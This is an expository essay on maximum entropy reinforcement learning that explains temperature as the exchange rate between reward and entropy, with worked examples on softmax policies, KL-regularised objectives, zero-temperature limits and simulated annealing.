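# Temperature as the exchange rate between reward and entropy

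## What do reward, entropy and temperature mean?

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by scoring it on both the reward it collects and the randomness of its choices. A coefficient called the temperature, written α, sets how much the randomness counts. Researchers have used the method on walking robots and on programs that play video games, and a closely related method shapes the answers of language models.

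Reinforcement learning studies systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, might be a robot arm's controller or a chess program. At each step, the agent is in some situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, while other policies spread it over several actions.

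A policy's expected reward is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by its probability. If a state offers three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, an agent that always takes the first has an expected reward of 1.0, and one that picks evenly among the three has an expected reward of 0.7. No mixture can beat 1.0, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. Much the same holds over long sequences of choices. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that a deterministic policy is optimal under the conventional objective whenever the agent can observe the full state.

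Reward alone gives an agent that already knows the rewards no reason to randomise. A random policy can still be useful because it keeps trying alternatives during learning, and because an agent that has learned several ways of doing a task can switch to another when one stops working. Anyone who wants such a policy has to include randomness in the objective, usually by adding entropy.

### Entropy

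The entropy of a policy π in a given state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. The quantity −log π(a) measures how surprising it would be to see action a: zero if the action was certain, and larger the rarer it was. Entropy is the average surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If one action has probability 1, nothing is surprising and H = 0. If n actions are equally likely, H = log n, the largest value that n actions allow. A fair coin therefore has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and an even choice among three actions has 1.099 nats. In general, a policy with entropy H is as spread out as an even choice among exp(H) actions.

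The formula comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which set three conditions for a measure of "choice" or uncertainty. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all options are equally likely, it should grow with the number of options. And if a choice is split into two stages, the total should equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second. For example, a choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 should have the same entropy as a coin flip followed, half of the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Only −Σ p log p meets all three conditions, up to a constant multiplier that sets the units. Shannon did not rely heavily on this theorem, though, and thought the measure's real justification lay in its consequences.

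### One choice

For a single decision, the maximum entropy objective is expected reward plus α times entropy:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π).

When α is positive, exactly one policy maximises J. It is the softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α):

π\*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α).

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and multiplying by α gives r(a) = α log π\*(a) + α log Z. Substituting this for r(a) in the objective, and collecting terms, gives

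J(π) = α log Z − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π\*(a)).

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π\*, written KL(π‖π\*), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The first term, α log Z, does not depend on π at all. So J is largest when π = π\*, and its largest value is

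α log Σ exp(r(a)/α).

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) gave essentially this argument in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. Dymetman (2026) obtained the same result in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, as one of several consequences of a single identity, without calculus or Lagrange multipliers.

Here is the solution for the three actions at two temperatures.

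| α | Probabilities of the 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 actions | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0002 | 0.973 | 0.584 | 1.031 |
| 1 | 0.425, 0.384, 0.191 | 0.809 | 1.047 | 1.856 |

At α = 0.1 the agent mixes the two good actions and almost never takes the bad one. Its policy is as spread out as an even choice among about 1.8 actions. At α = 1 that number rises to about 2.85, close to the maximum of 3, and the agent takes the bad action nearly one time in five.

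The policy depends only on the gaps between rewards, measured against the temperature α. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(gap/α), so at α = 0.1 a gap of 0.1 makes the better action e ≈ 2.72 times as likely, while a gap of 0.8 makes it about 3,000 times as likely. At α = 1 the same two gaps give ratios of 1.11 and 2.23. Every action keeps a nonzero probability while α is positive. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten, and Schulman and colleagues point out that one could remove the temperature entirely by rescaling the rewards. A temperature of 0.1 therefore means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

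The proof also shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by α times its KL divergence from the softmax policy. At α = 1, the optimum is 1.856, and an even split scores 1.799, far better than the 1.0 from always taking the best action. At α = 0.1, the optimum is 1.031, and always taking the best action still scores 1.0, while the even split scores only 0.810. The temperature α therefore determines which of these simple policies is the better approximation. It is also the amount of reward given up for one more nat of entropy at the optimum, and in this sense it acts as an exchange rate.

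The expression α log Σ exp(r/α) is often called the "soft maximum". It lies between the largest reward and the largest reward plus α log n, so it approaches the ordinary maximum as α shrinks.

The word "temperature" comes from physics. A physical system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. This Boltzmann distribution becomes the softmax policy when reward replaces negative energy. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) lists free energy, temperature and fluctuations among the physical concepts with direct counterparts in maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The analogy is imperfect because a physicist can measure the temperature of a gas, while the designer of a learning system has to choose α or a procedure for setting it.

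### Many choices in a row

Most problems involve a sequence of decisions, and each action affects which states come later. The many-step objective adds up reward and entropy along the way:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and π(·|sₜ) is the policy's distribution over actions in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of anything that happens later. It keeps the sum finite when the process never ends.

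Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, explain that practical algorithms typically discount the rewards but not the distribution of states the agent visits, so the objective they actually optimise is more awkward to write down. The formula above is the standard textbook version, and it is enough to show the trade between reward and entropy.

The solution reuses the one-step result. Let Q(s, a) be the total that the agent can expect, in reward and future entropy bonuses, if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Let V(s) be the best total available from state s, including the entropy bonus for the choice made there. Then

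Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

π\*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α),

where s′ is the next state. The second and third lines are the soft maximum and the softmax policy again, with Q in place of the immediate reward. Replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary maximum in the second line gives the standard equations of reinforcement learning. One can solve the soft version in the same way as the standard one, by starting from a guess and applying the first two lines over and over. Haarnoja and colleagues prove, in their 2017 paper, that the estimates converge.

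Because V includes future entropy, the agent favours states in which it can act freely later. Suppose that, in the three-action example, the agent must first choose between two doors, neither of which gives a reward. The left door leads to the state with the three actions, and the right door leads to a state with a single action, worth 1.0. The process stops after that second choice, and γ = 0.9.

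An agent that cares only about reward is indifferent between the doors, since it can get 1.0 behind either. At α = 0.1, the left state has a soft value of 1.031 and the right state has 1.0, and the agent goes left about 57% of the time. At α = 1, the values are 1.856 and 1.0, and it goes left about 68% of the time. The agent would also sacrifice some reward to go left. At α = 1, it would give up as much as 0.77 before the right door became more likely.

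An older technique, Boltzmann exploration, lacks this property. It computes ordinary values, without entropy, and applies a softmax only when choosing an action. With the two doors, it would split 50–50 at any temperature. Both methods randomise over actions, and they are identical in a one-step problem. The difference matters for what the temperature means, because in the many-step objective α sets how much reward both randomness now and options in the future are worth.

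The exponential form of the solution was already known in control theory, and Dymetman traces it to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) then used maximum entropy to infer drivers' goals from their routes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extended the idea to settings where the outcomes of actions are uncertain, and derived the soft recursion above, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) brought the objective to neural networks with continuous actions in an algorithm called soft Q-learning. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced the algorithm of the same name (SAC), which made the objective practical for a wide range of control tasks.

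### Staying near a reference policy

The entropy bonus rewards an agent for being close to uniform randomness. Often a designer has a better default in mind than uniform randomness, such as the behaviour of an earlier system that works reasonably well. Call this default the reference policy, π₀. The objective for one choice becomes

Σ π(a) r(a) − α KL(π‖π₀),

so that the agent pays for departing from the reference. The same proof goes through, and the best policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α). It starts from the reference and tilts it towards actions with high reward. The best value is α log Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α).

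Suppose the reference policy is bad and gives the three actions probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with the highest probability on the worst action. At α = 1 the optimal policy still takes the worst action 65% of the time. At α = 0.1 it takes that action only 0.2% of the time, and the other two probabilities (0.730 and 0.268) are almost what they were without any reference. A high temperature therefore keeps the optimal policy close to the reference, which makes it random only if the reference is itself random. An action with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

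If the reference policy π₀ is uniform over n actions, then KL(π‖π₀) = log n − H(π). The KL penalty then differs from the entropy bonus only by the constant α log n and gives the same optimal policy, so the entropy bonus is a special case of the KL penalty. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL form throughout and shows that exactly one policy is optimal at any positive temperature, whereas several policies can tie under ordinary reward maximisation.

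Over many steps, the equivalence between a uniform reference and an entropy bonus also requires every state to offer the same number of actions. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) meets this condition by using a single reference distribution over one fixed set of actions for all states. The two-door example does not meet it. Under a penalty for departing from uniform, the single-action state incurs no penalty and keeps its value of 1.0, while the three-action state falls to 0.921 at α = 0.1 and 0.758 at α = 1. The agent now leans towards the right door because the penalty, unlike the entropy bonus, does not add value for having more actions available.

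The reference form matters most for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual reference policy as the model from the previous stage, after training on example answers. The penalty keeps the new model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Papers in this area usually write β for the temperature.

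To keep each update small, many algorithms penalise the distance between the new policy and the one from the previous round of training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this penalty, which changes the update, from a penalty towards a fixed reference, which changes the objective. The coefficient sets how much reward the finished policy should give up only when the reference is fixed.

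## In what sense is the temperature an exchange rate?

The temperature α is an exchange rate in two senses. By definition, the objective counts every nat of entropy as worth α units of reward, a rate the designer chooses. At the optimum, α is also the reward per nat that the agent must give up to increase its entropy slightly. This second sense requires a proof and holds only for small changes.

### The frontier

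Any policy for a single choice has an entropy H and an expected reward R, so we can plot it as a point with H on the horizontal axis and R on the vertical axis. In the example with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, always taking the best action gives the point (0, 1.0), and choosing evenly among the three actions gives (1.099, 0.7). Always taking the worst action gives (0, 0.2), which has the same entropy as always taking the best but less reward. The frontier consists of the points with the highest reward possible for their entropy.

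A coin flip between the two good actions has 0.693 nats of entropy and earns 0.95. The softmax policy at α ≈ 0.18, with probabilities 0.632, 0.361 and 0.007, has the same entropy but earns 0.958. It takes the second-best action less often and makes up the lost entropy by occasionally taking the bad one, which adds a lot of entropy relative to its probability.

Every softmax policy lies on the frontier. Write H\* and R\* for the entropy and reward of the softmax policy at temperature α. Since that policy maximises R + αH, any other policy satisfies

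R ≤ R\* − α(H − H\*).

The right-hand side is a straight line through the softmax point with slope −α, and no policy lies above it. Any policy with entropy of at least H\* therefore has a reward of at most R\*, so the softmax point is on the frontier. The frontier touches the line at that point, so if the frontier is smooth there, its slope is also −α.

Calculus gives the same answer and also shows how fast the policy moves along the frontier. Let β = 1/α and log Z = log Σ exp(βr).

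1. Differentiating log Z with respect to β gives Σ r exp(βr)/Z, which is R.
2. Differentiating again gives dR/dβ = Var(r), the variance of the reward under the policy.
3. Since H = log Z − βR, it follows that dH/dβ = R − R − β Var(r) = −β Var(r).
4. Since dβ/dα = −1/α², the two rates of change are dR/dα = −Var(r)/α² and dH/dα = Var(r)/α³.

Dividing the change in reward by the change in entropy gives dR/dH = −α. The variance cancels, so the slope at a given α does not depend on the rewards, unless all actions earn the same reward. In that case the variance is zero, every α gives all actions equal probability, and more entropy does not reduce reward. The first two steps are standard in statistical physics, and *Thermodynamics and concentration* (2012) builds on them to express entropy as a double integral of variances.

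In the example at α = 0.1, the variance is 0.0021. Raising α to 0.11 adds about 0.02 nats of entropy and lowers the reward by about 0.002. That is roughly 0.1 of reward per nat, which matches the slope.

Over many steps, R and H become discounted totals of reward and entropy. The straight-line argument still applies, so α is still the marginal exchange rate between them. The variance formulas no longer hold, because the values Q change with α. The argument also works for a reference policy, with KL divergence in place of entropy. At the optimum, moving slightly further from the reference would increase reward by α per nat of KL divergence.

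### Marginal and average price

The exchange rate at a single temperature can be a poor guide to the reward lost in a large change. In the example, moving from α = 0.1 to α = 1 raises entropy by 0.463 nats and lowers reward by 0.164, an average of 0.35 per nat. Multiplying the entropy gain by the starting rate would predict a loss of 0.046, and using the final rate would predict 0.463. The actual loss is the integral of α over the entropy gained.

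| α | Entropy (nats) | Expected reward | Average price per nat since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1.000 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.973 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.954 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.047 | 0.809 | 0.69 |
| growing without limit | 1.099 | 0.700 | 2.12 |

The agent can gain more than half of the available entropy while losing only 0.027 of reward, because it can mix two actions that are nearly equally good. Gaining the last 0.05 nats reduces reward by four times as much, because the agent has to take the bad action more often.

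An agent that randomises only slightly loses very little reward per nat of entropy gained. If it takes the second-best action 1% of the time and the best one otherwise, it loses 0.001 of reward and gains 0.056 nats, or 0.018 of reward per nat. This ratio falls towards zero as the deviation becomes rarer, so an agent with any positive α randomises at least a little.

The difference between the marginal and average exchange rates also affects how to read the objective. At α = 1 the entropy bonus is 1.047, but the agent gave up only 0.191 of reward to get it. The bonus values all the entropy at the marginal rate, although the agent gained most of it by giving up much less reward per nat. A high score on the objective therefore does not mean that the agent has given up a lot of reward for its randomness.

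### Three problems with the same solutions

Setting the temperature is one way to pick a point on the frontier. A designer could also require a minimum entropy and maximise reward, or require a minimum reward and maximise entropy. For a single choice with known rewards, all three methods trace the same frontier.

The straight-line inequality shows why. The softmax policy at α = 0.2 has an entropy of 0.717 nats and earns a reward of 0.954. No policy with at least that much entropy can earn more, so this policy maximizes reward subject to a minimum entropy of 0.717 nats. No policy that earns at least 0.954 can have more entropy, so it also maximizes entropy subject to a minimum reward of 0.954. Conversely, entropy rises steadily with α, from 0 to 1.099 nats in this example, so each level in between corresponds to exactly one temperature. A designer who chooses an entropy therefore also sets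 the temperature, possibly without knowing its value.

The version with a minimum entropy is common in practice. In Haarnoja and colleagues' formulation of SAC, the agent maximises reward subject to a minimum expected entropy. The temperature α is the dual variable of that constraint, the rate at which the maximum achievable reward falls as the required entropy rises. Algorithms adjust α during training to keep entropy near a target, a technique that *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes as a key advance in recent maximum entropy methods. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) similarly limits the KL divergence from a reference policy and chooses the multiplier so that the solution meets the limit.

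In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) constrain the average entropy across states rather than the entropy in each state. They argue that forcing entropy to a fixed value would be a poor solution, because the agent should be able to act almost deterministically where one action is clearly better. Suppose an agent meets two states equally often, one offering rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 for its two actions and the other offering 1.0 and 0. With the same temperature of α = 0.2 in both, the agent has 0.663 nats of entropy in the first state, where acting randomly loses little reward, and only 0.040 in the second. It loses 0.022 of reward on average. If each state separately had to have the same average entropy, 0.352 nats, the agent would lose 0.062, nearly three times as much.

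The three problems no longer give the same policy when the task changes. Suppose that all three rewards in the earlier example double. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, the agent's entropy falls from 0.717 to 0.584 nats. With a fixed minimum entropy, the agent keeps the same policy, and the temperature doubles to 0.4. With a fixed minimum reward of 0.954, the agent now chooses evenly among all three actions, which earns 1.4, above the minimum. The equivalence therefore holds within one task, and a designer who works with several tasks has to decide which of the three quantities to keep fixed.

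### The parallel with physics

Physicists define temperature by the slope of a similar curve, 1/T = dS/dE, where S is a system's entropy and E its energy. In *The Space of Physical Frameworks (Part 2)*, Baez (2024) explains this definition in terms of prices. Entropy often grows without limit as energy grows, so a system cannot simply maximise it. Instead, the system maximises entropy minus the cost of its energy, much as a person weighs the pleasure of doughnuts against the displeasure of paying for them. If a unit of energy costs C, the maximum is where dS/dE = C, so C = 1/T and energy costs less when the system is hotter.

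Turning the fraction over gives dE/dS = T, the energy needed per unit of entropy. *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (Bédard, Berthelette and colleagues, 2024) argues that physicists should measure temperature this way, as the energy needed to raise a system's information capacity by one bit. Replacing energy with negative reward turns dE/dS = T into dR/dH = −α.

The parallel extends to average exchange rates. For a heat bath, an idealised system so large that its temperature never changes, Bédard and colleagues multiply the extra capacity by the temperature to get the energy it requires. For anything smaller, one has to integrate, as in the three-action example. The variance formula also has a physical counterpart. A system's heat capacity, the rate at which its energy rises with temperature, equals the variance of its energy divided by T² (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1). The formula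 for dR/dα is the same with the sign reversed. *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference* (2013) uses the heat capacity formula to bound how large heat capacity can be.

Baez also describes how the Legendre transform converts between the version with a fixed temperature and the version with an entropy constraint. Here, let V(α) = α log Z be the best value of the objective at temperature α. The highest reward available with entropy h is then the minimum of V(α) − αh over all α. For h = 0.717, this expression is 0.960 at α = 0.1, 0.954 at α = 0.2 and 0.993 at α = 0.5. The minimum is at α = 0.2 and equals the reward on the frontier. Knowing V(α) at every temperature is therefore enough to recover the whole frontier.

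Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, started with an observer who knows only a system's average energy. He proposed adopting the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit this average, which he considered the least biased estimate. The result is the Boltzmann distribution, with 1/T as the multiplier on the energy constraint. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts that Jaynes offered this as a general principle of statistical inference, applicable well beyond physics.

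The mathematics is the same as for the softmax policy, but nobody in Jaynes's setting gives anything up for entropy. The average energy is information the observer has, and the entropy measures what the observer does not know. Jaynes insisted, for example in *Inferential Scattering* (1993), that a probability distribution represents a state of knowledge rather than a physical situation. A policy describes what the agent will do. Jaynes's argument can support the softmax formula as a guess about someone else's choices, which is close to how Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used maximum entropy to model drivers. But it gives an agent that already knows its rewards no reason to randomise.

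Another difference matters more for the question of taste. Two bodies in contact exchange heat until their temperatures are equal, so there is a physical reason for one rate to apply to both. Nothing is exchanged between separate learning tasks, and a designer can use a different α for each.

### The units of reward

If we multiply every reward by a positive constant, we must multiply α by the same constant to keep the optimal policy the same. α is therefore measured in units of reward per nat of entropy, and 0.2 dollars per nat is the same as 20 cents per nat. Ordinary reward maximisation does not depend on the units, because the best action stays the best at any positive scale.

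A value such as α = 0.2 shows how strongly we prefer randomness only when we compare it with a difference in reward whose meaning we know. Suppose that the gap of 0.8 between the best and worst actions is the difference between a robot staying upright and falling over. With α = 0.2, a nat of entropy is then worth a quarter of that difference, and the robot takes the action that makes it fall about 2% as often as it takes the best one. If the gap of 0.8 represented a few millimetres of walking distance, the same α would mean a very mild preference for randomness.

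### Three tests of a stable preference for variety

Even with meaningful units, α might be only a setting that happened to work on one task. To call it a stable preference for variety, we would want the rate to stay the same when circumstances change in ways that should not affect the preference. Three tests of this seem reasonable.

One question is whether the same rate applies across tasks once reward has a common unit. Suppose two delivery robots are both rewarded in minutes saved. If one gives up two minutes for a nat of entropy and the other gives up ten, no single preference describes them both. Without a common unit, a change in α from one task to the next may only convert between units of reward. Most reinforcement learning tasks have no such unit. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues point out that the size of the reward differs between tasks and changes during training as the policy improves,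 so they prefer to adjust the temperature automatically. That may be sensible engineering, but it lets the rate vary, so its success is not evidence of a stable rate.

The preference should also not depend on how someone describes the options. Suppose that the designer lists the worst of the three actions twice, under two names. The task is the same, but at α = 1 the probability of taking that action rises from 19% to 32%, so the plain entropy bonus fails this test. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), which describes the inverse temperature as setting an "exchange rate" between information and utility, shows that the problem disappears if the agent has a reference policy that splits the action's probability between the two names. This works only because the designer has already decided how much total weight the action should get, however many names it has.

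Finally, a preference for variety should persist even when an agent has nothing left to learn or hedge against, although standard utility theory leaves little room for such a preference. Randomness helps an agent discover better actions, and it can also protect against a change in the rewards. According to *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), the temperature affects which altered rewards a policy is robust to. Both of these reasons to randomise serve reward, and they no longer apply once the rewards are known and certain not to change.

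An agent with a fixed α in its objective passes this last test trivially, because it keeps giving up reward for entropy however much it has learned. It is less clear that its designers would want it to. When Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC on simulated benchmarks, they used the policy's mean action instead of sampling one, which suggests they valued the randomness mainly for its effect during training.

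## What remains when the temperature falls to zero?

As the temperature α falls to zero, the softmax policy concentrates on the best action, and the reward it loses by randomising shrinks much faster than α. In the limit, the policy randomises only among actions that tie for best, and how it divides probability among them depends on how the temperature reached zero.

### How fast the loss disappears

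Halving the temperature squares the ratio exp(−g/α) between the probability of an action that falls short by g and that of the best action, so even a small gap soon becomes decisive. In the example with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the second action matters most:

| α | Probability of the 0.9 action | Reward lost | Simple bound, α log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
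| 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 | 0.011 |

The bound in the last column follows from the objective. The softmax policy maximises R + αH, so it scores at least as well as always taking the best action, which earns 1.0 with no entropy. The loss is therefore at most αH, which cannot exceed α log 3. This bound is loose because the entropy falls with the temperature. At α = 0.01 the policy's entropy is only about 0.0005 nats, so αH is about 0.000005, very close to the true loss.

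The same argument works over many steps, and for years the usual guarantee was that the loss shrinks in proportion to α. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss shrinks much faster in problems with finitely many states and actions, like exp(−Δ/α) times at most some power of 1/α. It also proves a lower bound with the same exponential and a different power of α, so nobody can improve the exponent.

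Δ is the smallest amount of reward the agent can lose, in any state, by taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards. It is 0.1 in the three-action example. In a long task, a single state where a suboptimal action is almost as good as the best one can make Δ tiny.

The exponential bound helps only when α is well below Δ. In the three-action example, Müller and Cayci's upper bound is 0.016 at α = 0.01, which is worse than the simple bound of 0.011. At α = 0.005, their bound is below 0.000002, while the simple bound is still 0.0055. A designer usually cannot tell whether α is small enough for the exponential bound to help because, as Müller and Cayci acknowledge, finding Δ generally requires solving the problem first.

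If someone fixes α without knowing the gaps, the worst-case loss is still proportional to α. With two actions, the largest loss is about 0.28α, which occurs when the gap is about 1.28α. The loss is lower at smaller gaps because each mistake matters less, and at larger gaps because the agent rarely makes mistakes.

Müller and Cayci's proof treats the inverse temperature β = 1/α as if it were time. For a single choice, differentiating the softmax formula gives

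dπ(a)/dβ = π(a) (r(a) − R),

where R is the policy's expected reward. Actions that earn less than the average lose probability, at a rate proportional to the shortfall, and this produces the exponential decay. Over many steps, the equation has the same form, with long-run values in place of immediate rewards. It is also the equation for natural policy gradient, a standard training method, when one runs it in very small steps on reward alone. An agent that starts from the reference policy and trains this way, with no entropy bonus at all, therefore has at time t exactly the policy that is optimal at temperature 1/t.

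The exponential rate is specific to entropy. Müller and Cayci also analyse other penalties on concentrated policies. With a logarithmic barrier, which penalises small probabilities more severely than entropy does, the loss shrinks only in proportion to α.

### Ties

If the rewards are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the softmax policy gives the first two actions equal probability at every temperature, and each probability approaches 0.5 as the temperature falls to zero. With a reference policy, the tied actions keep the reference's proportions, so a reference of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 leads to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the first two actions.

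At exactly zero, the objective is reward alone, and any mixture of the two good actions is optimal. As the temperature approaches zero, however, the optimal policies converge to the one with the most entropy among those that maximise reward. To see why, compare the optimal policy at some positive temperature α with any policy that maximises reward. The reward-maximising policy earns at least as much reward, but the optimal policy scores at least as well on reward and entropy combined, so it must have at least as much entropy. This holds at every positive temperature and therefore in the limit, where the policy also loses no reward.

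Over many steps, "the most entropy" refers to the discounted total over the states the agent visits. Müller and Cayci prove that the limit maximises this total or, with a reference policy, minimises the total KL divergence, as do Jhaveri and colleagues. In a later theorem, Müller and Cayci describe the limit as choosing evenly among the optimal actions in every state. This description is right for a single choice but can be badly wrong over many steps.

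Suppose the first state offers two actions, both with zero reward. One leads to an open state, where two actions each give a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The other leads to a narrow state, where one action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent can get a reward of 1 per step after either first action, so both are optimal.

At a low temperature, the open state has a value of 10 + 6.93α, because the agent collects log 2 nats of entropy at every step, and the narrow state has a value of almost exactly 10. After discounting, the first action's value is higher by 6.24α. This difference shrinks to zero as α falls, but the softmax policy divides values by α before comparing them, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays at exp(6.24) = 512. The agent therefore heads for the open state 99.8% of the time, however low the temperature.

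### Two temperatures instead of one

Jhaveri and colleagues propose the "temperature decoupling gambit" to keep the optimal actions that the ordinary limit nearly discards. The agent computes its values at one temperature, σ, and acts at a higher one, α. Both go to zero, but σ must shrink fast enough that σ/α does too. A common choice is σ = α².

In the example, the open state's lead is now 6.24σ, so the ratio of probabilities is exp(6.24σ/α). With σ = α², the agent picks the open state 65% of the time at α = 0.1 and 52% at α = 0.01, approaching an even split. The probability of actions that really are worse still falls to zero, because their shortfall stays fixed while α shrinks.

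The name comes from chess, where a gambit gives up material for a better position. At any positive temperature, the decoupled policy is suboptimal for the objective with entropy. In exchange, its limit is simply the reference policy restricted to optimal actions and rescaled. With a uniform reference, the limiting policy chooses evenly among all optimal actions in every state. The proof requires the reference to give the optimal actions at least a fixed positive probability in every state.

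Jhaveri and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with three states and two actions, using soft Q-learning, a uniform reference and a discount factor of 0.9. The ordinary and decoupled methods learned the same behaviour in two of the states. In the third, where both actions were optimal, the ordinary method collapsed onto a single action, while the decoupled method moved towards an even split. In theory, the collapse cannot have been total, because with two actions per state, this discount factor and a uniform reference, the exact ratio between the probabilities of two optimal actions never exceeds 2⁹ = 512, the value in the example above.

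The two limits correspond to two notions of diversity, which the open and narrow states make easy to compare.

| Limit | Probability of the open state | Entropy of the first choice (nats) | Total discounted entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.014 | 6.24 |
| Decoupled | 0.5 | 0.693 | 3.81 |

In the ordinary limit, the policy's first choice is less varied so that later choices can be more varied. In the decoupled limit, the policy is as varied as possible in each state, regardless of where the actions lead. "The most varied optimal behaviour" could mean either, so a request for it needs to specify which.

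The difference can matter in practice. Jhaveri and colleagues imagine a designer who dislikes an action, such as using a controversial phrase in generated text, but does not want to forbid it because it may sometimes be necessary. The designer gives it a low probability in the reference policy. In the decoupled limit, the resulting policy takes the action only where it is optimal, and rarely if other actions are also optimal. In the ordinary limit, it may take the action often. If the reference policy gives the route to the open state a probability of 1%, the resulting policy takes that route 84% of the time in the ordinary limit and 1% of the time in the decoupled limit.

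Policies with the same expected reward can also carry different risks. In a second test by the same group, one optimal action always gave a total reward of 2, and another gave 4 or 0 with equal probability. The two methods ended with different distributions of total reward, although both had the highest possible expected reward. Jhaveri and colleagues did not establish how quickly the decoupled policy approaches its limit, so a designer does not know in advance how low the two temperatures must be.

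### Continuous actions

Most of this depends on having a finite set of actions. Suppose an action can be any number between 0 and 1, the reference is uniform, and the reward is 1 at exactly 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. The best possible reward is 1, but a policy spread over the interval has zero probability of choosing exactly 0.5, so the softmax policy is uniform at every temperature and earns 0. Jhaveri and colleagues use this example to show that the limit of the regularised problem can differ from the original problem, though this cannot happen if values vary continuously with the action.

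Even with a smooth reward, the expected loss no longer shrinks exponentially as α falls to zero. If the reward falls off quadratically around its peak, the softmax policy is a normal distribution with variance proportional to α, and the expected loss is α/2 however sharp the peak is. There are always actions with rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum, so no positive gap Δ separates the best action from the rest.

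Jhaveri and colleagues also warn that, in continuous problems, the overall frequencies of states and actions may converge while the policy does not. Their decoupling result is harder to apply in these problems because a uniform reference assigns zero probability to a single best point.

### Annealing as a search method

A designer who wants only the best action may still start with a high temperature, usually because randomness helps with the search. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) popularized this idea. The method, named after the slow cooling that lets a metal settle into an orderly structure, keeps one candidate solution, such as a route through a list of cities, and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the solution by g with probability exp(−g/T). If T stays fixed, the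 candidates eventually follow the Boltzmann distribution, which is the softmax policy over solutions. Lowering T then concentrates the distribution on the best ones.

Cooling too fast can trap the search at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If escaping requires accepting a total worsening of d, each attempt succeeds with probability roughly exp(−d/T). For d = 1, escape therefore takes about 22,000 attempts at T = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at T = 0.05.

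Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, proved that the search reaches the best solutions with probability approaching 1 if the temperature at step k is at least c/log(1 + k), for a large enough c. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, showed that c is large enough for the schedule T = c/log(1 + k) exactly when it is at least d, the depth of the deepest trap. This is because the chance of escaping that trap at step k is about (1 + k) raised to the power −d/c. The sum of these chances is infinite if c ≥ d, so the search keeps getting out, and finite if c < d, so it may stay trapped forever.

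Logarithmic cooling is far too slow to use in practice. With c = 1, the temperature reaches 0.1 after about 22,000 steps, but reaching 0.01 would take more than 10⁴³. People who use simulated annealing therefore cool faster and accept the risk of a worse solution.

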